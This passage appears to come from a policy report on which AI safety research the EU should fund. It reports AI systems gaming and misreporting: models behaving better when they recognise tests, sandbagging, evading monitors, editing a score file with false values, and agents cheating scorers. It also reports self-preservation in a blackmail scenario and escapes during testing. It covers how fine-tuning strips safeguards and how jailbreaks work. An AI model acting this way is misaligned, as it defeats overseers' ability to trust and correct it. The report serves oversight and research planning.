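Harder tests are expensive because someone has to measure how long the tasks take people. Three people each attempting 20 tasks of 270 hours would need 16,200 hours in total, almost ten years of full-time work for one person. METR's November update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

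AI may eventually make test design cheaper, but current models are not yet good enough at it. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A public programme would still need to pay experienced people to design its tests, even if software could run many of them.

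Tests can also make models look more capable than they are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the models complete much shorter tasks in real work than forecast, and that the gap is growing. He suggests that tests favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer, which are easy to score.

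His evidence is useful, but the tasks employees give a model don't necessarily show the limit of what it can do, and someone planning an attack might push it much harder. The disagreement matters for enforcement because a score that is too high could lead to unnecessary restrictions, while one that is too low could let a dangerous model through. Researchers could help settle it by comparing test scores with real use, but they would need company data.

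Developers already build many tests, so public money should pay for ones they can't see in advance. Tegmark and colleagues stress that evaluators need to keep their tests secure and update them over time, which calls for closed storage and a permanent budget. A university group could design the tests without access to a closed model, and the AI Office could then use its legal powers to run them.

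### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. If it recognises a share q of the tests, the misbehaviour rate that the evaluators measure is

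q × 1% + (1 − q) × 10%

If the model recognises 80% of the tests, the evaluators measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.8%. If the next version recognises 95%, they measure about 1.5%. The new version appears almost twice as safe, although both misbehave 10% of the time in real use.

Casper and Mindermann report that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo therefore concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

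A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so evaluators can't solve the problem by discarding every test in which the model mentions being evaluated. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment, and warned that a future model might misbehave less in tests only because it had learned to avoid detection. METR could not rule this out with ordinary tests before release, and would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

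Researchers outside companies can still do some of this work. They can look for clues that reveal a test, such as unrealistic names or an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave, and measure how an open-weight model responds when they remove those clues. They can also train an open-weight model to behave differently in tests and check whether a proposed method detects the difference. The hardest step is confirming the results on the largest closed models.

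The duty to evaluate a model with state-of-the-art methods depends on this work, because a test that the model can recognise may not reveal how it behaves in use. Developers have some incentive to study the problem, since an unreliable model can embarrass them, but less incentive to publish a method that would make a model they have already released look worse. The risk that this research also advances capabilities is moderate. More realistic tests can become better training material, although a method for detecting when a model recognises a test does little to make the model more useful.

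### From a score to a risk estimate

Even a valid score doesn't tell a regulator how much harm a model is likely to cause. For misuse, a simple estimate would be

extra harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage per success

Suppose criminals attempt 200 attacks on hospitals a year, each successful attack causes EUR 10 million of damage, and access to the model raises their success rate from 2% to 5%. That access would lead to six additional successful attacks a year and EUR 60 million of extra damage. It might also lead more people to try, which would increase the total further.

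An uplift study can estimate the difference between the two success rates by having one group attempt a task with the model and another without it. These studies are often too small to give a precise answer. If a study could only place the increase between zero and eight percentage points, the estimate of extra damage would range from nothing to EUR 160 million. A provider would emphasise the bottom of that range, and the AI Office would need good reasons to act on the top.

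Rare behaviour is even harder to estimate. If a model misbehaves with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent tests is

(1 − p)^n

A model that misbehaves in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. Passing them all therefore doesn't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%, which could mean almost 10,000 failures a day if people used the model a million times daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble normal use, which is doubtful because models may recognize that they are being tested and behave differently.

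Casper and Mindermann point out that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests did not detect that GPT-4o had become so sycophantic that it encouraged some users' unhealthy behaviour. Participants in a large competition found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low, with its assumptions made explicit. A provider might argue, for instance, that its model can't help an amateur make a weapon because it fails at a particular laboratory step. The AI Office could then challenge that specific claim instead of proving that the whole model is dangerous. Nuclear power and aviation already use similar methods to deal with missing evidence, but these methods are not yet common in AI.

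A provider and a regulator also need to agree on how much risk is too much. Thresholds are important in both the AI Act and the Code of Practice, but it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) cites this gap as its reason for asking 166 experts for their views.

Developers' own commitments don't fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve developers' policies and found them so vague that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its promises. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%, three times the median. Casper and Mindermann add that some companies have revised their frameworks after a model crossed a threshold in the earlier version.

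These findings make research on common thresholds a strong candidate for public funding. The AI Office needs such thresholds to challenge a provider's judgement that a risk is acceptable. More precise risk estimates would let developers work with smaller safety margins, but each developer would prefer a threshold that its own models pass. Much of the research requires no access to unpublished models, and it would do little to help anyone build a more capable one. Researchers can inform the choice of threshold, but elected governments should decide how much risk the public has to accept.

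### Independent evaluators

A regulator will trust a risk estimate more if it doesn't come from the company that wants to sell the model. CFG's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* observes that developers still carry out most evaluations themselves. The few outside evaluators depend on the developer for access, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

METR's work illustrates the problem, although METR is unusually open about it. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions and understood the review to be a check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on unpublished information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It had evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under similar terms.

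Anthropic later gave METR much deeper access. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from August to October 2026, interviewed employees and studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

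But Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. It said the details could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the cuts included the analysis of what might slow progress down. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

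Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, because publishing everything could intensify the AI race. But that justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, not from regulators. If the AI Office had commissioned the study under its own powers, its staff could have checked the evidence and published only the conclusions.

Technology could make deeper access less risky for both sides. Casper and Mindermann describe a double-blind arrangement in which the evaluators can't copy the model and the developer can't see the tests. The evaluators might load encrypted tests into a secure computer that also holds the model, and only the agreed results would leave it. Researchers know such systems are possible but still have to work out how much access each kind of test needs and make the systems efficient enough for frequent use. The systems would also have to contain the models, since the escapes in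 the summer of 2026 happened during testing.

Research on how to protect both developers' secrets and evaluators' tests would directly help meet the Code's requirement for independent evaluation. Developers have reason to protect their own secrets but much less reason to build systems that hide the tests from them, so research on protecting the tests needs another source of money. University teams can develop prototypes with open-weight models, but the AI Office may have to require providers to cooperate before the teams can use those prototypes on commercial models.

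CFG hopes that private companies will do much of the evaluating and projects annual revenue of about EUR 80 billion for them by 2030. It assumes that evaluators will capture about a third of a wider market that could be worth EUR 81 billion to EUR 810 billion. The projection also covers AI in banks, hospitals and many other businesses. The few providers with systemic-risk duties are a far smaller market, perhaps too small to keep evaluators independent. Public money should therefore go to shared infrastructure and new methods, while providers pay for their own routine audits through a body they don't control.

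### Learning from incidents

Evaluations take place before anyone knows what will go wrong, so researchers also need to study the failures that occur. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts assessed 27 possible safety measures and rated incident reporting and pre-release outside audits among the most effective.

The AI Act already requires upper-tier providers to report serious incidents, but researchers can't tell from the number of reports alone which model is more dangerous. Suppose one provider reports 30 incidents in 300 million tasks and another reports five in 10 million. The second provider reports fewer incidents, but at five times the rate. If it also detects only half of its incidents, its true rate is ten times the first provider's reported rate. To compare the models, researchers would need data on how much people use each one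 and how thoroughly each provider looks for problems.

Researchers can sometimes detect problems before companies report them. Casper and Mindermann cite a study of posts on a ChatGPT discussion forum, which found a sharp rise in people describing emotional dependence nearly six months before the mainstream press covered it. Such studies don't need developers' cooperation, but they can only find harm that users notice and talk about.

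Near misses are often visible only inside a company. OpenAI told METR about cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these cases. Companies might look less carefully if every disclosure automatically led to a fine. The AI Office may therefore get more useful information by being lenient with companies that report near misses promptly.

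Incident analysis can also show when more research isn't needed. Casper and Mindermann conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases, authorities should enforce their use and save research money for failures that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

Aircraft manufacturers pool accident data even though they compete, because a crash hurts the whole industry. AI developers have a similar interest, but none has enough reason to maintain a database for the others. A public institute could maintain one at modest cost and with almost no effect on AI capabilities. It would need to withhold technical details that could help someone repeat an attack.

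### Chips that could verify a developer's claims

Some of the AI Act's duties depend on how much computing power a provider used to train a model. A training run on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 29 days. At present the AI Office would have to rely on company records and other outside evidence to check a claim about such a run.

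With hardware-enabled mechanisms, each chip could produce a signed record as evidence of how much computation it had done and, in some designs, what kind and for whom. An inspector could check the signature without seeing the developer's code or data. Casper and Mindermann point out that the same technology could help rival countries verify an agreement to limit AI development.

CFG recommends that the EU invest in these mechanisms but acknowledges that the technology is unproven and that no complete solution exists. It may be impossible to make the chips secure against tampering. Buyers with privacy concerns might also refuse to use them. If someone learned to forge the signed records, they could be worse than no records, because inspectors would stop looking for other evidence. Even a secure chip can't record work that a developer moves to ordinary chips.

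Chip companies have little reason to develop the technology until governments require it, but governments can't sensibly require it until it works. Public funding could break this deadlock. It would be best to pay one group of researchers to build prototypes and another to attack them, and to continue funding the work only if the prototypes withstand the attacks. Outsiders can do much of this with existing hardware, but building the technology into commercial AI chips would need the cooperation of designers such as Nvidia and AMD.

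The commercial case for investing is weak. CFG sees an opportunity for Europe in a possible market of EUR 13 billion to EUR 75 billion by 2034, but that market depends on international rules that don't exist, and CFG notes that Europe lacks expertise in designing AI chips. A small trial in a secure European data centre would test the idea without relying on that market.

### What to fund first

The table answers the four questions for each kind of research. These answers are judgements, and a funder should revise them when companies' spending or the AI Office's access changes.

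| Research | Duty it would serve | Would companies do it anyway? | Can outsiders do it? | Would it advance capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods | Partly, but they would know the tests in advance | They can design tests, but need access to run them on closed models | Considerably, if developers can train on the tasks |
| Evaluation awareness | Evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods | Partly | Yes on open-weight models | Somewhat |
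| Risk estimates and thresholds | Assess and mitigate systemic risk | Probably not for common thresholds | Mostly | Very little |
| Secure access for evaluators | Appoint independent evaluators | Only the parts that protect their secrets | They can build prototypes | Very little |
| Incident analysis | Report serious incidents | Only for their own incidents | Yes for public cases, but not for most near misses | Very little |
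| Verification hardware | Notify the Commission of models above the computing threshold | Probably not without a legal requirement | They can build and attack prototypes | Very little |

Common thresholds and incident analysis are the best places to start. They need relatively little access and carry little capability risk, so a funder could begin immediately with a modest budget.

Tests of dangerous abilities and work on evaluation awareness should get the most money, even though they raise more problems with access and capability risk. Without reliable tests, there would be few results to compare with a threshold and little for an independent evaluator to run. The funder can reduce the capability risk by keeping the test tasks closed, and the AI Office can provide some of the access.

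Funders should pay for secure access in stages, making the larger payments only once a provider has agreed to connect a commercial model or the AI Office has required it to. They should give verification hardware a small budget now, because chips take years to design, and increase it only if independent attackers fail to break the prototypes.

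## Which research would make the models themselves safer?

A test can show that a model is dangerous, but the provider needs a working safeguard to reduce the danger. Researchers are trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, make them harder to misuse, read their internal state, and train or design them to do what people intend. Some of this work has advanced much further than the rest. The case for public funding again depends on how relevant the research is to the law, whether companies have their own incentives to do it, whether outsiders have the access they need, and how likely it is to make models more capable.

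### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models

The main threat to safeguards in open-weight models is fine-tuning, in which users continue a model's training on their own examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make doing so slow and expensive.

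The most durable safeguard so far is to remove dangerous material before training starts. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some of them on data without texts related to biological weapons. A program searched each document for listed terms such as "pathogen". The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

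The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material through fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the conversation. No safeguard in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such information.

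Retraining on 300 million tokens is also cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. In their experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to study proteins. The largest model became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but no worse for other proteins. Retraining on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for at most $79.

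An attacker would still need suitable data and the skill to use it, so filtering could stop an amateur but would hardly delay an organised group. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked on both studies, so the criticism doesn't come from opponents of filtering.

Filtering seems to work best when the dangerous knowledge makes up a whole field of science. Casper and colleagues report weaker results for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking knowledge may be even harder to filter out, because people need the same knowledge to defend networks.

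*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether missing information alone explains why filtered models resist retraining. It describes a quick change to how an unfiltered model stores some of its parameters. The model's answers stay the same, but it takes longer to retrain than a filtered one. A fair test should therefore let the attacker change how the model stores its parameters before retraining it.

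### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers can also try to remove knowledge that a model has already learned, which is called unlearning, but a little retraining usually restores that knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead suppress the knowledge while the model is still learning. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

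They then counted how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

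Suppression did little damage to the models' general abilities. With suppression, retraining the largest model took 20 times as long as it did with filtering alone, compared with three times as long for the smallest. But 2.09 million tokens is still very little. One modern AI chip could process them in about half a minute, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. On medical questions, suppression no longer outperformed a more precise form of filtering by the end of a longer attack.

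The value of these methods depends on how the cost of undoing them grows with model size. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training. If the same share applied to a model at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, retraining would take about 3,800 chip-hours, or $15,000 at $4 an hour, which would deter more people than $100 does. However, the share may not stay constant, since it grew with model size in the protein experiments but fell in Glarou and Jaggi's models that used filtering alone. A public funder could pay for an experiment with larger models, which could help settle the question.

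Other researchers try to protect a model's refusals instead of removing its knowledge. As few as ten harmful examples can be enough to make a model stop refusing. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the defenders simulate an attack by training a copy of the model on harmful examples, and record how far each parameter moves. They call this set of movements δ. They then train the original model, whose parameters are θ, to keep the following quantity low:

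α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

L measures how badly the model predicts safe answers, and α is the weight on staying safe after an attack. The defenders reuse each δ for many training steps before simulating a new attack, which saves computing power.

After one kind of attack, models with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers 56% of the time on a standard test, compared with 18% for models trained with this method. After another kind of attack, the figures were 76% and 71%. How well a defence appears to work can therefore depend heavily on the attack used to test it.

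*TamperBench* (2026) runs many kinds of attack on models' safeguards in a common test, and notes that developers often evaluate safety only on the unmodified model. The AI Office could ask providers of open-weight models with systemic risk to report how much it costs to undo their safeguards under such a test. That figure would also give researchers a measurable target.

### Misuse of closed models

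The developer of a closed model can screen requests and answers, block suspicious users and fix weaknesses after release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes the model as much more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users flagged as high risk, and tested it against jailbreaks that had worked before.

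These are the company's own claims, and the overview doesn't give a figure for how often attacks still succeed. Defenders have to stop every method of attack because an attacker needs only one that works. Better refusals cannot fully solve the problem, because a network administrator and a burglar may ask the same question.

Developers already have commercial reasons to work on these safeguards, and they can see attacks on their own systems that universities don't see. Europe would gain more by paying outsiders to attack the safeguards and report the results to the AI Office.

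### A safeguard that became weaker

Developers also monitor their models' behaviour, partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI acknowledges that this has become harder. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra deliberately did badly without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

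Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The change still shows that a safeguard can weaken as models improve, even when the developer is trying to preserve it. A funder should therefore pay to retest important safeguards on each new generation of models, and a provider's safety case shouldn't depend on only one safeguard. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

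### Reading a model's internal state

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes one of the most promising results. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers find the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later. They can then list the words whose patterns are active at a given moment, including words that never appear in the answer.

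The researchers changed these patterns to check that they affect the answer. When they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

The method has already revealed problems that ordinary tests could miss. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and it never did. But the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the scenario, and when the researchers switched off such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, an audit found the model editing a score file instead of improving the system it was working on. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false values.

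A regulator could use such readings as leads. If "manipulation" becomes active while a model edits a file, an inspector can look at the file. The absence of suspicious words is much weaker evidence, because these patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and Anthropic calls the method imperfect. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms "currently largely unsolved", even for open-weight models.

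Different analysts may also draw different conclusions from the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied a method that identifies which parts of a model are responsible for a behaviour. The study applied it to GPT-2 small, a very old model, with thousands of combinations of settings that a competent analyst might choose, and turned each result into the kind of statement a company could include in its AI Act documentation.

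Two settings chosen at random from the 7,561 that produced a statement disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common to its late layers. Requiring every analyst to use the same evaluation metric reduced disagreement only to 59%. The results still contained information, because they were more stable than random selections of the same size. The study covers one model and one task. It also concerns documentation for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, which fall under another part of the Act. But it shows why the AI Office shouldn't accept an interpretability report until someone has tested the method behind it.

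*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) also warns that a readable result still needs validation before an auditor relies on it. A useful trial would have one team plant hidden goals in some open-weight models and ask other teams to find them. The trial would measure how often a tool misses a hidden goal and how often it raises a false alarm.

False alarms matter a lot when problems are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and a tool detects 90% of them but also flags 10% of the harmless models. It would flag nine dangerous models and 99 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models would be dangerous. The AI Office would need to know these error rates before it could justify an order to a provider.

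### Giving models reliable aims

Alignment training is meant to make a model pursue what its developers intend, and it has made measurable progress. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra may behave worse when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, as in the blackmail experiment.

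A more basic obstacle is that developers train models by rewarding work that reviewers approve, which can go wrong when reviewers can't tell whether the work is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can solve 60% of its tasks and that reviewers approve 95% of correct solutions. If it admits failure on the rest, it gets approval on 57% of all tasks. If it instead submits wrong but convincing answers, and reviewers accept 80% of those, its approval rate rises to 89%, so training would reward it for bluffing.

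A penalty could remove this incentive. If reviewers detect 20% of the wrong answers, the penalty for each detected one must be more than four times the reward for an approval. If they detect only 5%, it must be more than 19 times the reward. Penalties that large would also punish honest mistakes and could teach the model to avoid difficult tasks. Helping reviewers detect more errors would be better.

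Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI models on work that people can't easily check. Researchers try to divide the work into steps that people can check, or use other AI models to point out mistakes. Universities can study these methods on problems whose answers the researchers know but the reviewers don't. It is uncertain whether these methods would work on problems that nobody can solve without AI.

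*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems used for safety research could produce a convincing argument that the next model is safe, with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then release the model with false confidence. This could happen even if no system was trying to deceive anyone.

Companies need better oversight to sell AI for complex work, so they will pay for some of this research. But they have less reason to study cases where a popular training method fails. Better oversight could also speed up capability research by making it easier to train models on difficult tasks, a risk the Singapore Consensus raises.

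### Designs meant to be safe from the start

Another approach is to build systems that need less correction. Some researchers confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training so that the developer can delete that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this yields one model for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and another for everyone else.

More ambitious proposals would change what an AI system does. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, wants to build systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals of their own. Other researchers want a mathematical proof that a system will stay within set limits. This would require a precise description of those limits, a model of how the system's actions affect the world, and a program that checks the proof. The approach could work for a controller that must keep the pressure in a tank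 below a certain level, but nobody knows how to define "do no harm" with the same precision for a chat assistant.

Developers also have little commercial reason to choose these designs if doing so makes their products less useful. A system that only gives advice would probably earn less than one that also does the work. Public funding could therefore support ideas that companies neglect, though adoption would again depend on a rule.

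Developers could also adopt designs that are harder to oversee. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Publicly funded research could measure how much performance is lost by keeping a model's reasoning readable, which would help governments decide whether to require readable reasoning.

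### When AI does the safety research

An Anthropic study published in August 2026 could change which research public money should fund. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct ten common failures in other models, including deception, flattery, compliance with jailbreaks, social bias and privacy violations.

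For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from a survey of earlier research, then proposed training methods, tried them on a small open-weight model and shared their results. Each attempt could use one chip for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests and rejected any method that significantly reduced its general abilities. The researchers hid one more test from the agents.

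The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Models trained with the leading methods also scored higher than the untrained models on the hidden tests, and the methods chosen for further checks worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model.

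For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers, each with up to eight hours, proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

However, the comparison favoured the agents. They could learn from each result and try again, while the people had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if all the methods were equally good, random variation would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Anthropic also sells the model that did the research, so an independent group should repeat the study.

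Agents are still much cheaper than human researchers, at about $4 an hour in model fees compared with $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 in fees and, at $5 per chip-hour, up to another $1,200 for chips. That is less than twice the cost of one researcher for eight hours. But if a person then spent an hour checking each of 150 methods, that would cost $22,500, about ten times as much as running the agents.

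Some checking would be necessary. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but others copied the format of the tests or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. The monitors could miss agents that were better at hiding such behaviour.

The study supports paying for computing power when a failure already has good tests and possible solutions are cheap to try. It offers weaker support for cutting research staff. People chose the failures and validated the tests, and the agents relied heavily on published human research. Of the agents' methods for reducing flattery, 98% built on one existing approach. In a single trial, removing the survey of earlier research cut the share of the problem the agents solved from 29% to 21%. The agents also can't optimise against a failure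 that nobody has noticed or learned to measure.

A European funder should therefore spend less on staff who search for small improvements to known methods, and more on people who discover new failures, build tests and check results. It should buy computing power so that AI agents can do the searching. But if it pays a developer for access to those agents, its safety research would depend on the companies that research is meant to scrutinise. It could start by repeating the study with open-weight agents on a public supercomputer to see how much worse they perform than the original agents.

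### Can outsiders do useful work?

Sceptics of public funding are partly right that only leading developers can do useful safety research, because they have the newest models and the most computing power. No university could have trained the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 or examined its predecessor's internal state before release. Results from small models may also not hold for large ones. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective.

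But outsiders have led much of the work on safeguards for open-weight models. The nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford produced *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi, at the Swiss university EPFL, used no more than five chips at a time. Training one model of the size used in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 16,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $63,000 at $4 per chip-hour, which a research grant could cover.

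Outsiders can also build on what developers publish. Anthropic released code for its interpretability method and helped create a demonstration on open-weight models, so a European group can look for errors in the method without special access. The sceptics' argument is strongest for alignment training and the robustness of closed models, where a grant would achieve little without access.

### Priorities for a European funder

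I would be misleading to treat these areas as equally good investments. A European funder should rank them as follows:

1. Safeguards for open-weight models. Outsiders already lead this work, experiments are affordable, the market offers little reward for it, and a better safeguard would have an immediate legal use. No safeguard may ever stop a determined attacker, so the programme should pay for attacks as well as defences.
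2. Testing interpretability tools. The AI Office needs alternatives as written reasoning becomes less reliable. Developers will keep inventing tools, but public money should establish their error rates.
3. Supervising work that people can't check. Success would matter more here than in almost any other area, but companies already pay for part of the research, and it carries more risk of advancing capabilities.
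4. Safe-by-design systems. These deserve a small, long-term budget because companies neglect them and most ideas will probably fail.
5. Training against failures that researchers can already measure. Developers and AI agents can do most of this, so public money should go to new tests and some computing power.
6. Robustness of closed models. Developers have the access and the incentive to do this themselves.

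CFG counts both the hardening research and basic safety science among its most urgent policies. It selected its policies from more than forty, using its evaluators' judgements of urgency, difficulty and performance across different futures. Those judgements give the top of this ranking some support, but they are expert opinion, not evidence that the research will succeed.

### The case for present harms

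Some people would object that this ranking gives too little weight to harms that AI already causes, such as bias and violations of privacy. They can point out that estimates of future catastrophes depend on disputed forecasts. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights. And more capable models won't necessarily be fairer, since scores on the test of equal treatment in the *Safetywashing* study were only weakly correlated with capability.

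The answer depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose research could reduce the harm from either bias or catastrophe by 1%. If bias harms one million Europeans a year, the research would spare 10,000 of them. If a catastrophe would harm 100 million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the research would spare an expected 1,000 people a year. If the chance is 1 in 50, it would spare an expected 20,000. Catastrophic harm would usually be more severe for each victim, but nobody can estimate its probability well enough to settle the argument.

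The ranking therefore shouldn't exclude present harms. Anthropic's agents reduced social bias and privacy violations on existing tests, which suggests that developers could correct many known problems cheaply. It is harder to find out whether those tests reflect what happens to people in Europe. A model might pass an American test of racial bias and still be biased against a Roma job applicant in Slovakia. Public money should fund researchers who know the affected communities and their languages to measure such harms, and developers should pay to correct them.

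## What has the EU funded so far?

The EU funds research mainly through seven-year programmes such as Horizon 2020 (2014 to 2020) and Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027). Horizon 2020 ended almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nobody could design its calls around the chat assistants that the AI Act now regulates.

Horizon Europe had a topic on gender, race and other biases in AI as early as 2021, according to Ideal-ist, a network of national advisers on EU digital research funding. The EU also funds Networks of Excellence, in which universities and research institutes from several countries work together on a theme. One of them, ELSA, works on safe and secure AI.

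The EU's clearest funding for the safety of general-purpose models dates from 2025, shortly before the AI Act's obligations for their providers began to apply. This funding is a small part of the EU's AI budget, and the label "trustworthy AI" makes it hard to find.

### What "trustworthy AI" covers

EU funding calls use the label for at least three aims. One is adoption, such as helping hospitals use AI to read scans. Another is general reliability, such as making sure a car's camera still recognises a stop sign with stickers on it. A third is the safety of general-purpose models, such as finding out whether a chat assistant could help someone make a weapon.

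The EU's EUR 90 million call on AI in science mainly supports adoption. EUbusiness' *14 billion funding for Horizon Europe research and innovation* describes the call as supporting trustworthy AI applications in advanced materials, agriculture and healthcare. A better way to discover materials, for example, may be valuable, but it doesn't help the AI Office check a model.

The label can be used even more loosely. The European Commission's *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond* announces EUR 112 million under a heading that includes "trustworthy artificial intelligence services". The three topics funded are decentralised AI processing, industrial uses of computing networks, and data centres that use less energy, none of which is about whether a model is dangerous.

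The text of a call is therefore a better guide to what it funds than its heading. A call funds the safety of general-purpose models if it names general-purpose or frontier models and requires work on finding, measuring or reducing the harm they could do. It funds general reliability if it requires work on reducing failures in AI of any kind. A call that pays for capability research counts as neither, even if it also includes a promise of trustworthy results.

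### Grants for testing general-purpose models

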